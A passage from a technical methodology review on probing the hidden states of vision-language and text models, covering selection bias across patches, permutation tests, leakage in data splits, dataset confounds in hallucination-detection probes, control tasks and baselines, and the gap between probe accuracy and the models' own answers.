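The best of 256 independent patches scores on average about 2.8 standard deviations above the mean, at 60%. A layer with no information about edge direction could therefore appear to be ten points above chance. Averaging over layouts does not help, because each figure in the average is already the best of 256.

The effect is smaller for properties with more options, partly because they have more test diagrams. The same calculation gives 25% for five options, where chance is 20%, and 16% for eight options, where chance is 12.5%. These figures are rough upper limits. Neighbouring patches have similar hidden states, so 256 patches give fewer than 256 independent chances of a lucky score.

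The "not present" label has the opposite effect, because on a patch without useful information the probe will tend to predict "not present" and score well below 50%. The 60% figure therefore applies only to probes that can detect the target but not, say, which way its arrow points. Both effects make plain chance the wrong baseline, and it is hard to predict which error is larger.

Neither the paper nor its appendices correct for this. A permutation test would deal with both problems, and it needs no new training:

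1. Keep the probe's predictions for every patch and every test diagram.
2. Within each layout, shuffle the true labels among the diagrams, using the same shuffle for all patches.
3. Score every patch against the shuffled labels, take the best patch in each layout and average over the layouts.
4. Repeat this 1,000 times and count how often the result is at least as high as the real one. Adding one to this count and dividing by 1,001 gives the p-value.

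If 30 of the shuffled results reach the real score, the p-value is 31/1,001, or about 0.03. Using one shuffle for all patches preserves the similarity between neighbours, and "not present" predictions stay wrong under every shuffle, as they are in the real test. If the researcher also picked the best layer, step 3 has to pick the best layer as well. (Control tasks, which retrain the probe on random labels, answer a different question.)

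The test shows whether there is any signal, but the best patch's accuracy still overstates the signal's strength. To get an unbiased estimate, the researcher can choose the patch using half of the test diagrams and report its accuracy on the other half.

The selection effect does little harm to the paper's conclusions about the main diagrams, because it can only raise the edge probes' scores, and most of these stayed at or below the threshold in the encoder anyway. The flowchart results are more vulnerable. All ten properties tested, including edge direction, passed the threshold in the vision encoder. But the edge probes had a single test layout, and the larger images contain more patches, so one is more likely to score well by chance. The drawing program, Mermaid, may also have raised the score for edge direction. It arranges nodes according to the arrows between them, so reversing an arrow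 may have moved the nodes, and a probe could then read the direction from their positions.

### Keeping familiar material out of the test

The number of test images can also mislead, as in the flowchart study. To test the number of nodes, Yoshida and colleagues took four flowcharts, with seven, eight, nine and ten nodes, and made 100 versions of each by changing colours and line styles. These 400 images contain only four independent cases. If the output of a probe on some patch doesn't depend on colour or line style, and is effectively a random choice among the four counts for each flowchart, the probe has a (1/4)⁴, or 1 in 256, chance of getting every image right. With several hundred patches, a probe on one of them could easily score 100% by luck. A permutation test would have to shuffle whole flowcharts, and four flowcharts allow only 24 arrangements.

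With photographs, the usual problem is that the same scene appears in both the training and test data. Suppose a researcher takes 20 photographs in each of 50 kitchens, and the cup stays on the same side of the plate within each kitchen. A random split will put photographs of almost every kitchen in both sets. A probe can then predict the label by identifying the kitchen, without any information about left and right. Keeping all photographs of a kitchen in the same set prevents this. Brown and colleagues similarly kept all questions about a room in one fold.

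Paired images should also be kept together when the data is split, because separating them can make a probe's accuracy too low rather than too high. If each photograph has a mirror image with the opposite label, a random split will often put one in the training set and the other in the test set. A probe that has learned to associate the scene with its training label will then get the test image wrong. This can push accuracy below chance and hide information that the hidden states contain.

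Even when the test scenes are new, a probe for the coordinates of a point in a chart could memorise each grid position as a separate case. Tartaglini, Grant and colleagues (2025) prevented this in *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models* by keeping some combinations of values out of training. Their scatter plots have eight possible x values and eight possible y values. Each x value appeared in training with only six of the y values. The remaining 16 of the 64 combinations appeared only in the test, so the probe had to decode x and y separately. They trained the probe on 1,200 images and tested it on 400.

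The probes read the coordinates with 100% accuracy from the vision encoders of all three models in the study, LLaMA-3.2, LLaVA-OneVision and InternVL3. This is strong evidence against memorised positions, but weaker evidence that the encoders represent the values on the axes. Both axes in the benchmark's plots always run from 0 to 8, so a point with x = 3 always has the same horizontal location in the image. If the probe's images had the same axes, the probe could succeed by reading that location alone. Testing it on charts with other axis ranges would show whether it had learned to read axis values or only locations.

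These probes were also very large. For LLaMA-3.2, Tartaglini and colleagues joined the hidden states of all 1,601 patches into one vector of about two million numbers. Such a probe can combine information from the whole picture, while the diagram study's probes used one patch at a time. The two studies are therefore compatible, even though Tartaglini and colleagues found relations between objects easy to read from the encoder (distances between points, also with 100% accuracy) and the diagram study found them hard to read.

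A third way to design the test set is to change the property and leave its usual surroundings in place. A probe for dogs might respond to leads, lawns and people looking down rather than to the dog itself. In *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained probes on LLaVA-1.5-7B using 7,000 ordinary photographs, half of them with dogs, and set aside an eighth of the 7,000 for validation. They then tested the probes on 177 photographs in which a black rectangle covered the dog. A probe that relied on the surroundings would still classify these photographs as containing a dog.

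The probes were right on 94.9 to 100% of these photographs, depending on the layer and on whether they read image or text positions. The model's own answers were right on 80.8%. But the correct label was "absent" for every test image, so a probe that always answers "absent" would score 100%. Such a bias is plausible because the training photographs had no black rectangles, and the probe may treat anything strange as "no dog". The test needs a matching set in which the dog stays visible and a rectangle of the same size covers something else.

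### When the source of an item predicts its label

Many researchers pool several datasets to get enough examples, which adds a confound if the label is more common in some datasets than in others. The risk is high for probes that predict whether a model will hallucinate, that is, give an answer that the picture contradicts or does not support. The labels for these probes mark the model's own errors, which are more common on some datasets than on others.

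Such studies usually report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen hallucinated answer higher than a randomly chosen correct one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

Suppose there are two datasets with 100 questions each, and the model hallucinates on 10% of the first and 60% of the second. A probe that recognises only the dataset gives every question in the second a higher score. The second dataset contains 60 of the 70 hallucinated answers, and the first contains 90 of the 130 correct ones. With only two possible scores, the AUROC is the average of these two shares:

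(60/70 + 90/130) / 2 = 0.77.

Within either dataset, the same probe has an AUROC of 0.5.

In *HALP*, Kogilathota, E G and colleagues (2026) pooled six datasets with 10,000 questions in total, ranging from simple questions about whether an object is present to visual illusions, trick questions and mathematics. GPT-4 judged the answers of eight vision-language models, and the researchers trained small neural networks to predict GPT-4's verdict from each model's hidden states before it had produced a word. The probes worked best on the last token of the question, where the final-layer probe reached an AUROC between 0.90 and 0.93 for seven of the models.

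The paper does not report a baseline that predicts from the dataset alone, an AUROC for each dataset, or a test on a dataset left out of training. It does give results by question type, averaged over the models, which allows a partial check. Hallucination rates range from about 6% to 47% across types. Ranking questions only by the rate for their type gives an AUROC of roughly 0.63 to 0.64, well above 0.5 but far below 0.90. Within the two largest types, which make up 60% of the questions, the probes still reach about 0.86. Question type therefore cannot explain most of the result.

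The dataset might explain more. Each type can contain questions from several datasets, and the rates for a single model may differ more than the averages do. Results from early layers suggest a simple cue. At the first layer of the language model, probes on the last token already reach 0.86 for three of the eight models. A single layer can do little to compare the question with the picture, but it may be enough to pick up the question's wording and format. For two other models, the first-layer probes are at chance, so this evidence does not apply to all eight.

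The split may introduce another confound. Kogilathota and colleagues divided the questions at random, keeping only the proportions of hallucination types equal. Datasets such as POPE contain several questions about the same picture, so a picture can occur in both the training and test data. This matters most for the probes that use only the vision encoder's output. They reach up to 0.79 without access to the question, and part of that score could come from recognising familiar pictures or the style of a dataset's pictures.

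The probes do worst on questions about time and video, the type with the most hallucinations, where their AUROC is 0.46. A probe that raised its score for every question of this type would improve the pooled result, even if it couldn't distinguish hallucinated answers from correct ones within the type. But there are only 170 such questions, and about 34 of them would be in the test set, so the AUROC of 0.46 is too uncertain to support a strong conclusion.

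Researchers have run the missing checks on text-only language models and found a large confound. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk et al., 2025) studied RAGTruth, a dataset that combines question answering, summaries and descriptions of structured data. LLaMA-2 7B hallucinated in 86% of the data descriptions, compared with 52% of the answers and 46% of the summaries. A rule that marks every data description as hallucinated had an AUROC of 0.71, while ReDeEP, the leading detector at the time, had 0.73 to 0.75 depending on the version.

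For the 0.73 version, Dubanowska and colleagues also calculated the AUROC within each task and got 0.64 for question answering, 0.58 for summaries and 0.40 for data descriptions. The pooled figure was higher than all three, a clear sign that differences between tasks had inflated it. A simple linear probe showed the same pattern, with 0.80 on the pooled data and 0.64 to 0.69 within tasks. When they trained the probe on RAGTruth and tested it on SQuAD, a question-answering dataset, its AUROC fell to 0.51.

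A probe may fail to transfer even if it had not recognised the dataset. Hallucinations in a summary may differ from those in a short answer, and a probe could detect one kind well and miss the other. The results within each task are more direct evidence, because every item in a task comes from the same source.

The prompt can also reveal the label. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) tested 22 hallucination detectors for text-only models on six datasets. Four of the datasets put both the correct and the hallucinated answer into the prompt. On one of these, a measure of word overlap reached an AUROC of 0.98 without access to hidden states. On RAGTruth, where the models had written their answers freely, all 22 detectors scored between 0.43 and 0.57. Some probes did also succeed on HaluBench, which has no answers in the prompt, reaching 0.91. But HaluBench covers several fields, so it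 needs the same check by source before that figure can be interpreted.

The easiest safeguard is to calculate the AUROC within each dataset and average the results. This uses all the data, and the probe cannot raise its score by recognising which dataset an example came from. Training on five datasets and testing on the sixth is a harder test, and closer to how people would use the probe on new questions. A designer can also balance the hallucination rates across datasets before training. In the example with rates of 10% and 60%, bringing the second dataset down to 10% means keeping its 40 correct answers and only about 4 of its 60 hallucinated ones. Weighting the examples differently avoids discarding answers. Either way, the designer has to redo the balancing for each model, because different models make different errors.

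## Choosing controls for a trained probe

Balancing the data protects only against confounds that the designer has thought of. It doesn't stop a probe from scoring well by memorising a label for each word, as in the example of nouns and verbs. To estimate how well a probe could score this way, researchers train it a second time on labels unrelated to the property.

### One random label per word

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, developed this method on ELMo, a 2018 text model. Their main probe predicted each word's part of speech from its hidden state, choosing among 45 tags. For the control task, they drew one random tag for each word type (distinct word). If they drew "adverb" for "cat", they labeled every "cat" an adverb in both the training and test sentences, whatever the context. They drew tags in proportion to their real frequencies,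 so each tag was about as common in the control task as in the real one.

The random tags follow no linguistic pattern. But "cat" has the same tag everywhere, so a probe can still succeed on new sentences if it recognises the word from its hidden state and remembers the tag. The highest possible score is the share of test words that also occurred in training, plus chance accuracy on the rest. Selectivity is the difference between the two accuracies:

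selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

Suppose a probe scores 85% on the real task and 80% on the control task, giving it a selectivity of 5 points. It could have reached 80% by memorising words, so its 85% is weak evidence that the hidden states encode the property. A second probe that scores 83% and 55% is slightly less accurate but provides better evidence, because its selectivity is 28 points. However, selectivity doesn't show how much of a score came from memorisation. The first probe may have used the property for all its answers, even though the control shows that memorisation could have produced a similar score.

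In the ELMo study, a linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so its selectivity was only 4.5 points, compared with 26.0 for the linear probe. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units left accuracy on the real tags almost unchanged at 97.2% but lowered accuracy on the random tags to 80.6%. Dropout, which switches off random units during training and was the most popular way to constrain a probe, did not reliably increase selectivity.

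### Why shuffling labels item by item proves so little

Some later work keeps the random labels but drops the rule that items of the same type share one. Barez and colleagues, for example, describe a control task as one that assigns random labels to inputs. If every item gets its own random label, a test item's label has no connection with its hidden state or with anything in the training data, so no probe of any size can beat always guessing the most common label except by luck. Selectivity then becomes accuracy on the real task minus chance, and it is just as high when the real task has a confound.

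For example, suppose the photographs of 50 kitchens are split at random into training and test data, and the hidden states identify the kitchen perfectly but contain no information about where the cup is. The table gives the expected accuracy, in per cent, of a probe that uses only the kitchen's identity.

| Labels | Cup always on the same side within a kitchen | Cup on each side in half of a kitchen's photographs |
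|---|---|---|
| Real | 100 | 50 |
| Shuffled item by item | 50 | 50 |
| One random label per kitchen | 100 | 100 |
| Real labels shuffled within each kitchen | 100 | 50 |

In the first column, shuffling labels item by item gives this probe a selectivity of 50 points, the highest possible, although it has not learned to distinguish left from right. Assigning one random label to each kitchen gives it a selectivity of zero.

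The second column shows how a structured control can be too harsh. Recognising the kitchen does not help with the real task, but a probe can still memorise one random label per kitchen. A probe with real spatial information that scored 85% would therefore get a selectivity of −15 points. Shuffling the real labels within each kitchen avoids this because it preserves how often the cup is on each side there. The shuffled control measures how much the confound helps on this dataset, while the control with one label per kitchen measures how easily the probe could exploit such a confound.

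Shuffling labels item by item is still modestly useful, because a test score clearly above chance would expose a mistake in the evaluation, such as choosing the best layer on the test items. A researcher can also use the *training* accuracy on shuffled labels to measure how much a probe can memorise.

### How two 2026 studies assigned their labels

Zhang, Fang and Liang (2026), in *Cosine Misleads*, studied models that produce a few extra vectors, a kind of visual scratchpad, between processing a picture and answering. They trained five versions of Qwen2.5-VL-3B and fitted linear probes to predict the correct letter, A to D, for the 191 questions of V\*Bench, a test of visual search in cluttered scenes. The probes scored 48.7 to 69.1% on the hidden state that produces the answer and 32.5 to 41.9% on the last scratchpad vector.

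For the control, Zhang and colleagues gave each question its own random letter. They report selectivity above 25 points at the answer and below 10 at the scratchpad, and conclude from the first figure that the probe's capacity is not the only explanation. But each hidden state has 2,048 numbers and each round of training used only about 153 questions, so a linear probe could almost certainly fit any set of letters assigned to those questions. The control does not reveal this capacity because the probe is scored on test questions, whose random letters cannot be predicted.

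The control letters were also equally likely, but the correct answer was A for 71 questions, B for 70, C for 27 and D for 23. Always answering A scores 37.2%, so a probe that learned only the most common letter would get a selectivity of about 12 points. Four of the five scratchpad probes score below 37.2%, which supports the paper's view that those vectors contain little about the answer. The weakest probe at the answer position beats this baseline by 11.5 points, a much smaller margin than the reported selectivity suggests.

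Probes on the average hidden state of the question's tokens, reported in the paper's appendix, are a more informative baseline. They scored 43.9 to 62.2% across the five versions. In the version where they scored 62.2%, the probe at the answer position scored 64.9%. The question's wording may give away part of the answer, or its tokens may already contain information from the picture. Repeating the run without the picture would distinguish between these explanations.

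*CARD* (Majumdar, Kögel and Bulling, 2026) tests whether vision-language models keep track of what a character in a small grid world can see. Two characters hold levers that open gates for a third, the traveller. Each scenario has two versions, one where the character in question can see the crucial event and one where it happens out of sight. The model gets several frames and a statement, such as that the character saw the traveller cross. The probe predicts from the model's hidden states whether the statement fits the frames.

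Majumdar and colleagues retrained their probes on randomly permuted labels. For three of the four models in the study, they report 47.4 to 52.0% on these labels and 91.6 to 100% on the real ones, a selectivity of at least 43 points. Permuting the labels breaks their link with every cue, spurious or genuine, so a probe exploiting spurious correlations would not do well on the permuted labels, contrary to the researchers' reasoning.

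The paper's other controls are more useful because they target specific confounds. In the out-of-sight scenarios, some captions contained an extra clause about the character's ignorance. Some frames also showed the character's limited view, while others showed the whole grid. Majumdar and colleagues trained new probes on three altered versions of the data.

| Change to the data | Accuracy of the new probes |
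|---|---|
| A similar clause added to the captions that lacked one, views unchanged | Not reported |
| Whole grid and original caption throughout | Within 2 points of the standard version |
| Ignorance clause added where the character can see the event, no change of view | Near chance |

The second version is good evidence that a probe can succeed without the clause and the change of view, but the original probe may still have used them, because a retrained probe can learn to use whatever cues remain. Testing the original probe on the altered data would show whether it did. The true and false statements also still differ in wording, and only a probe trained without the frames would show how well a probe can tell them apart from wording alone.

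The third result is puzzling, and the description of the experiment does not make clear whether the clause was added to the captions of only one class or both. If it was added to only one, a probe should have detected it easily and scored far above chance. If it was added to both, a probe could not have used it to tell the classes apart, so chance was the only possible outcome.

### One label per object, template or scene

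A multimodal version of Hewitt and Liang's control needs something to take the place of the word type:

1. Choose what the probe might memorise, such as the object, the question template or the scene.
2. Draw one random label for each object (or template, or scene), in proportion to the real label frequencies.
3. Give that label to all its items, in training and test data alike.
4. Train the same probe, with the same settings, on the same hidden states, and score it on the test items.
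5. Repeat with several random draws and subtract the average from the real accuracy.

*Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (Aduah and Meyer, 2025) applied the word-based version to six languages. Raw accuracy on parts of speech was high throughout. Selectivity was positive at every layer for five of the languages but not for Igbo, where raw accuracy alone would have been misleading.

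A type can also be a combination of words. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, probed text models for statistics of two-word and three-word sequences, and gave each pair or triple one random label. For a question about where the cup is relative to the plate, the pair "cup, plate" is a better type than "cup", because a probe could memorise the pair's usual arrangement.

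The method works only if the types occur in both training and test data and there are many of them. If the researcher has already kept each kitchen on one side of the split, a kitchen control correctly falls to chance, because memorising kitchens no longer helps. With only two templates, a random draw will often give both the same label or reproduce the real labels exactly. With so few types, it is simpler to report the score from always predicting the most common real label for each template.

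In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) used both kinds of structured control on text models. They took hidden states from step-by-step answers and copied each one into a run in which the model had to answer immediately. Their probe predicted whether the model would answer correctly in that run. The model was correct more often with states from early in the chain, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position.

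One control assigned the same random label to all states at a given position. The other shuffled the real labels among states at the same position, which preserved each position's success rate. The table gives the average AUROC over 25 tasks.

| Labels | LLaMA 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| One random label per position | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| Real labels shuffled within each position | 0.55 | 0.53 |

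Shuffling the labels item by item would have given a score of about 0.50 and hidden the effect of position. Position explains only a small part of the result. Qwen's probe clearly failed on a task about judging causes, where it reached 0.52, which was 0.02 below the control with one label per position.

The same designs would work for pictures. For a probe that predicts hallucinations, the researcher can shuffle the labels within each source dataset and picture. Any advantage the probe has over this control then reflects only differences between answers about the same picture.

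### Mirage Probes and its text baseline

*Mirage Probes* (Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2026) checks more thoroughly than most studies whether a probe relies on surface wording. It starts from the finding that models often answer questions about a missing picture as if they could see it, and examines whether something similar happens when the picture is there. The probes are meant to detect from the hidden states whether an answer used the picture.

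Nobody can directly observe whether a model used the picture to answer, so Ben-Levi and colleagues inferred it from a second run without the picture. They labelled an answer "mirage-like" if both runs gave the same answer in similar words (a cosine similarity above 0.7 between the word counts). They labelled it "non-mirage" if, without the picture, the model said it was unsure or could not answer. They excluded all other answers. These labels can be wrong, because a model may read the picture correctly and still give the answer it would have guessed without it.

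To control for wording, Ben-Levi and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini rephrase each question four times without changing its meaning. When one version of a question led to a mirage-like answer and another to a non-mirage answer, they paired one answer of each kind, so that both had the same picture and nearly the same question. A second, unpaired dataset contains all the labelled answers, with at most one of each kind per original question.

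The text baseline is a simple Naive Bayes classifier that uses only which words and two-word phrases occur in the model's answer. It scored 45 to 67% when trained on the paired data and 67 to 82% when trained on the unpaired data, so the label can often be predicted from the text of the unpaired answers alone.

The table compares it with linear probes in two models, Ovis2.5-2B and Qwen3-VL-32B. Each probe reads either the hidden state or the output of one component of a layer. The attention column shows the highest accuracy across all attention outputs. Accuracies are in per cent, and chance is about 50%.

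| Data | Model and benchmark | Examples | Text baseline | Hidden state | Feed-forward output | Best attention output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paired | Ovis, VQA-RAD | 98 | 61.9 | 75.0 | 76.3 | 74.7 |
| | Ovis, MMMU-Pro | 48 | 57.7 | 65.0 | 61.7 | 68.0 |
| | Ovis, MedXpertQA | 18 | 66.7 | 68.0 | 63.3 | 70.0 |
| | Qwen, VQA-RAD | 222 | 59.1 | 72.0 | 74.0 | 81.0 |
| | Qwen, MMMU-Pro | 314 | 54.8 | 57.8 | 59.7 | 63.7 |
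| | Qwen, MedXpertQA | 202 | 45.5 | 57.2 | 60.0 | 69.3 |
| Unpaired | Ovis, VQA-RAD | 235 | 75.4 | 68.1 | 71.6 | 75.2 |
| | Ovis, MMMU-Pro | 144 | 81.1 | 73.1 | 67.8 | 77.0 |
| | Ovis, MedXpertQA | 33 | 67.5 | 57.1 | 61.9 | 85.7 |
| | Qwen, VQA-RAD | 418 | 77.1 | 61.4 | 59.1 | 69.1 |
| | Qwen, MMMU-Pro | 792 | 81.5 | 65.1 | 63.1 | 69.6 |
| | Qwen, MedXpertQA | 410 | 79.6 | 63.2 | 64.2 | 67.1 |

On the paired data, the linear probes beat the text baseline in 17 of 18 comparisons. In the other, the probe scored 63.3% and the baseline 66.7%, which contradicts the paper's statement that the probes were ahead for every model, benchmark and component.

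On the unpaired data, the text baseline beats the probe in 17 of 18 comparisons. The one probe that beats the baseline scored 85.7% on a dataset of 33 examples. Only a fifth of these were used for testing, so the score means 18 correct predictions out of 21 over three splits, and it comes from the best of all the attention outputs. The unpaired results therefore provide no evidence that the probes detect anything beyond wording. Ben-Levi and colleagues acknowledge that probes trained on these data probably pick up textual cues, at least for MMMU-Pro and MedXpertQA.

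The paired results look better, but some of the margins are tiny. For Ovis on MedXpertQA, the probe on the hidden state leads by 1.3 points after training on nine pairs. The comparison also favours the probes. The unpaired datasets are two to three times as large as the paired ones, so the text baseline may have fallen partly because it had fewer examples. Training it on a random unpaired sample of the same size would show how much of the drop comes from the pairing. A text classifier with no pretraining also needs more examples than one trained on a large model's hidden states. A classifier trained on vectors from a text-only language model, given the same question and answer, would be a fairer baseline.

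Pairing the questions does not fully match the answers either. Among the 24 MMMU-Pro pairs for Ovis, hedging phrases were 16.7 points less common in mirage-like answers, compared with 7.6 points in the unpaired data. With so few pairs, this may be chance, but hedging is the kind of cue that the pairing was meant to remove.

The paper's most accurate probe uses the difference between the hidden states with and without the picture. Trained on pairs, it scored 97.4% for Ovis on VQA-RAD and 96.0% for Qwen. But the run without the picture also defined the labels. If the model responded in that run that it could not see an image, the answer was labelled non-mirage, so the probe may only be detecting that response. The text baseline did not have this advantage. Anyone who has run the model without the picture can apply the labelling rule directly and doesn't need a probe.

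The abstract's conclusion that the text baseline rules out surface lexical confounds is too strong. The paired data suggest that hidden states contain something that a simple word classifier could not learn from the same few examples. That difference could still come from longer patterns of wording, or from the length and style of an answer. The limitations section makes a narrower claim, that the baseline rules out one specific class of surface features.

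The same caution applies to its proposal that there are two kinds of mirage, one in which the model relies on the text and one in which it constructs a false picture internally. Ben-Levi and colleagues present this distinction as a hypothesis. Their main evidence is that probes worked best on VQA-RAD, where nearly all the questions require a picture. But accuracy did not improve when they trained probes only on the questions from the other two benchmarks that require a picture.

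### Baselines from the input and from untrained networks

A probe's accuracy is also easier to judge when compared with the accuracy of the same probe trained on something simpler than the model's hidden states. The simplest choice is the raw input, such as the words of the question or the average colour of each image patch. If a probe can predict the label from those, the model need not have computed anything for the probe to succeed.

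An untrained network is a stricter baseline. It has random weights and usually the same architecture as the model, so it mixes its inputs without having learned anything. Aduah and Meyer used untrained networks where a word-based control task does not fit. For names, which can span several words, they gave the models under study new random weights. For the topic of a news article, which belongs to the whole text, they used an untrained LSTM. A random vision encoder may still preserve colours and rough positions. If a probe on it distinguishes left from right in simple drawings, only the extra accuracy of a probe on the trained encoder reflects what that encoder learned.

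*An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) argues that randomising the labels and randomising the hidden states are equivalent controls. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) gives a reason to run both anyway. In its experiments, accuracy on a word-based control task dropped substantially when an untrained model replaced the trained one. Control accuracy therefore depends on how easily the probe can recognise a word from the hidden states, as well as on what it can memorise.

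Comparing layers is harder when accuracy and selectivity favour different ones. In Hewitt and Liang's study, a linear part-of-speech probe was 0.6 points more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, but 5.4 points more selective on the second. The probe may be more accurate on the first layer only because that layer makes the words themselves easier to recognise, not because it represents parts of speech better.

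Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, address this by giving the baseline to the probe. They train one probe on the baseline B alone and another on B together with the hidden state R. The information that R adds about the label Y is

H(Y | B) − H(Y | B, R),

where H is the remaining uncertainty, measured as the lowest average log loss that a probe of the chosen kind can reach.

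Subtracting the accuracy for B from the accuracy for R gives a different result. For example, suppose B contains the names of the objects, and their usual arrangement is correct in 80% of photographs. R encodes the cup's position only in the 20% with an unusual arrangement, and is blank in the rest. If left and right are equally common, a probe on B scores 80%. A probe on R is right in the unusual cases and guesses when R is blank, so it scores 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 60%, which is 20 points below the baseline. A probe given both inputs scores 100%, because it can choose the usual arrangement whenever R is blank. The formula gives about 0.72 bits, which is all the uncertainty remaining after B.

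On ELMo, subtracting the baseline gave 0.20 bits of information about parts of speech in the first layer and 0.16 in the second. Conditioning on the baseline gave 0.22 and 0.20, which halves the apparent loss between the layers from 0.04 to 0.02 bits. Deeper layers of RoBERTa also retained the information that was not in the input vectors.

The method would suit the *Mirage Probes* data well. A researcher could train one probe on features of the wording and another on the same features plus the hidden state, then check whether the second does better on new questions. The method accounts only for confounds in B, and only as far as the chosen kind of probe can use them. With a few dozen examples, adding the hidden state's thousands of values could also make the second probe worse through overfitting.

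### The dispute over probe size

The ELMo results favour small probes, since adding a hidden layer of 1,000 units barely raised accuracy on the real task but greatly raised it on the control task. Pimentel and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, recommend the opposite. They argue that a probe estimates how much information the hidden states contain about a property, and that a weak probe underestimates it, so researchers should use whichever probe performs best, however complex. They also object that a control task with one fixed tag per word is rather trivial, because it removes the ambiguity of real language, in which "light" can be a noun, a verb or an adjective.

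Their definition implies, as they recognise, that a hidden state cannot contain more information about the label than the input it came from. The pixels of a photograph already determine where the cup is, so by this measure no layer of a model can improve on them. Hewitt and colleagues compare this to an encrypted document, which contains the same information about its topic as the readable version but is far less useful. They conclude that probing should measure how accessible information is to a specified kind of probe.

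Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure effort as well as accuracy. They count the bits needed to send the labels to someone who has the hidden states, including the bits needed to describe the probe. A regular pattern takes few bits to describe, while thousands of unrelated word labels take many, even if the probe gets them right. Voita and Titov tested this on Hewitt and Liang's control tasks, using a large probe that had shown low selectivity, and found that their measure did not require the same careful tuning of the probe. Researchers still have to decide which kinds of probe to consider.

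The right probe size depends on the claim. A large probe that combines all the patches is reasonable for showing that a vision encoder preserves enough information to locate a point in a chart. Showing that the encoder has already put the coordinates into an easily readable form requires a simple probe, because a large one might compute them itself.

Training probes of several sizes, each with its own structured control, is often more informative than choosing one size. If accuracy rises with probe size on the control but not on the real task, as happened with ELMo, the larger probe is mainly better at memorizing. If accuracy rises only on the real task, the hidden states probably contain the property in a form that a linear probe cannot decode.

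## Comparing what a probe reads with what the model answers

A probe often scores much higher than the model it is attached to. Some of this gap arises because the two are usually tested in different ways. The language model may also lose information that the vision encoder has, which is the conclusion usually drawn from the gap.

### Three probes and the model's own answers

*Response Wide Shut?* (Chandhok, Fan and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models released between 2021 and 2024. BLIP-2, InstructBLIP, LLaVA-1.5 and LLaVA-NEXT generate their answers with a language model. For CLIP, ALBEF and CoCa, the researchers used the option whose text best matched the image as the model's answer.

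The tasks were naming common objects, naming one of 15 dog breeds or 15 bird species, counting up to four objects, and saying whether one object was left of, right of, above or below another. For each task, Chandhok and colleagues trained separate linear probes on the outputs of the encoder, the projector and the language model, averaging each output over all positions. They also asked the model itself the question, with a list of options.

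The table gives results in per cent. The last column gives CLIP's results. CLIP has the same kind of encoder as the LLaVA models and was not trained on these tasks.

| Task (chance) | Model | Encoder probe | Projector probe | Output probe | Text answers | CLIP, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common objects (6.7) | LLaVA-NEXT 7B | 97.3 | 96.6 | 94.1 | 94.1 | 95.6 |
| Dog breeds (6.7) | LLaVA-NEXT 7B | 90.4 | 87.2 | 37.5 | 31.0 | 84.0 |
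| Bird species (6.7) | LLaVA-NEXT 7B | 90.0 | 85.0 | 22.5 | 18.0 | 71.0 |
| Counting (25) | LLaVA-NEXT 7B | 94.4 | 95.7 | 81.2 | 81.2 | 49.0 |
| Spatial relations (25) | LLaVA-NEXT 7B | 49.8 | 49.8 | 37.6 | 37.6 | 31.0 |
| Spatial relations (25) | LLaVA-1.5 13B | 50.5 | 49.0 | 72.6 | 74.0 | 31.0 |

On dog breeds, a probe after the projector is 87.2% accurate, but the model's text answers are only 31.0% accurate. Chandhok and colleagues conclude that the language model loses the information, and suspect its training is the cause, since only 0.17% of LLaVA's fine-tuning examples concerned dog breeds. A larger language model helps. The 34B version of LLaVA-NEXT named 49.4% of the breeds correctly, even though the probe on its encoder scored about the same as before (91.0%).

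As a control, they retrained the probes on shuffled labels, and the probes scored 4.7 to 6.1% on dog breeds. Like other item-by-item shuffles, this control provides little evidence about the gap. In the same control, the output probe for counting scored only 9.0%, where guessing gives 25%. With about 2,160 test scenes, that score is too low to be bad luck and is probably due to a fault in that run or a misprint.

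### Labels, names and the last layer

The dog-breed probe was trained on 1,500 labelled photographs, about 100 per breed, while the model was given a question and a list of breed names. The probe only has to separate 15 groups of dogs, but the model also has to match the name "bluetick" to the right group.

CLIP's results help to estimate how much training on labels improves accuracy, because CLIP is also given only the names. It recognised 84.0% of the dogs, and a probe trained on its encoder recognised 94.0%. For birds, the figures were 71.0% and 95.0%. Training on labels therefore added 10 points for dogs and 24 for birds, much less than the gaps of 59 and 72 points between LLaVA-NEXT's encoder probe and its answers. This supports Chandhok and colleagues' conclusion, but CLIP had far more opportunity than LLaVA's language model to connect breed names with pictures, because its image and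 text encoders were trained together on a vast number of captioned pictures.

Counting gives the opposite result. CLIP scored 49.0% without training and 93.5% with a trained probe. LLaVA-NEXT's own answers scored 81.2%, well above CLIP's score without training. The gap between LLaVA-NEXT's answers and the encoder probe could come entirely from the 21,600 labelled scenes used to train the probe.

The answer format may also have lowered the models' scores. The sample prompt for the LLaVA models limits answers to one word, but seven of the 15 dog breeds and 14 of the 15 birds have longer names. The answer "spaniel", for example, follows the instruction but does not distinguish the Japanese spaniel from the Blenheim spaniel. If Chandhok and colleagues used this wording for breeds and birds too, some of the errors are unrelated to vision.

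Neither labels nor format can explain why the probe on the language model's output also did badly on dog breeds. It had the same training labels as the other probes and did not need the breed names, yet it scored 37.5%. The information may be gone by the last layer, or the probe may have missed it because it used an average over all positions in that layer, whereas the model computes the first word of its answer from the final position alone. On simple computer-generated scenes, LLaVA-NEXT 7B named 97.7% of the objects correctly and the output probe only 94.2%, so the probe can miss information that the model still has.

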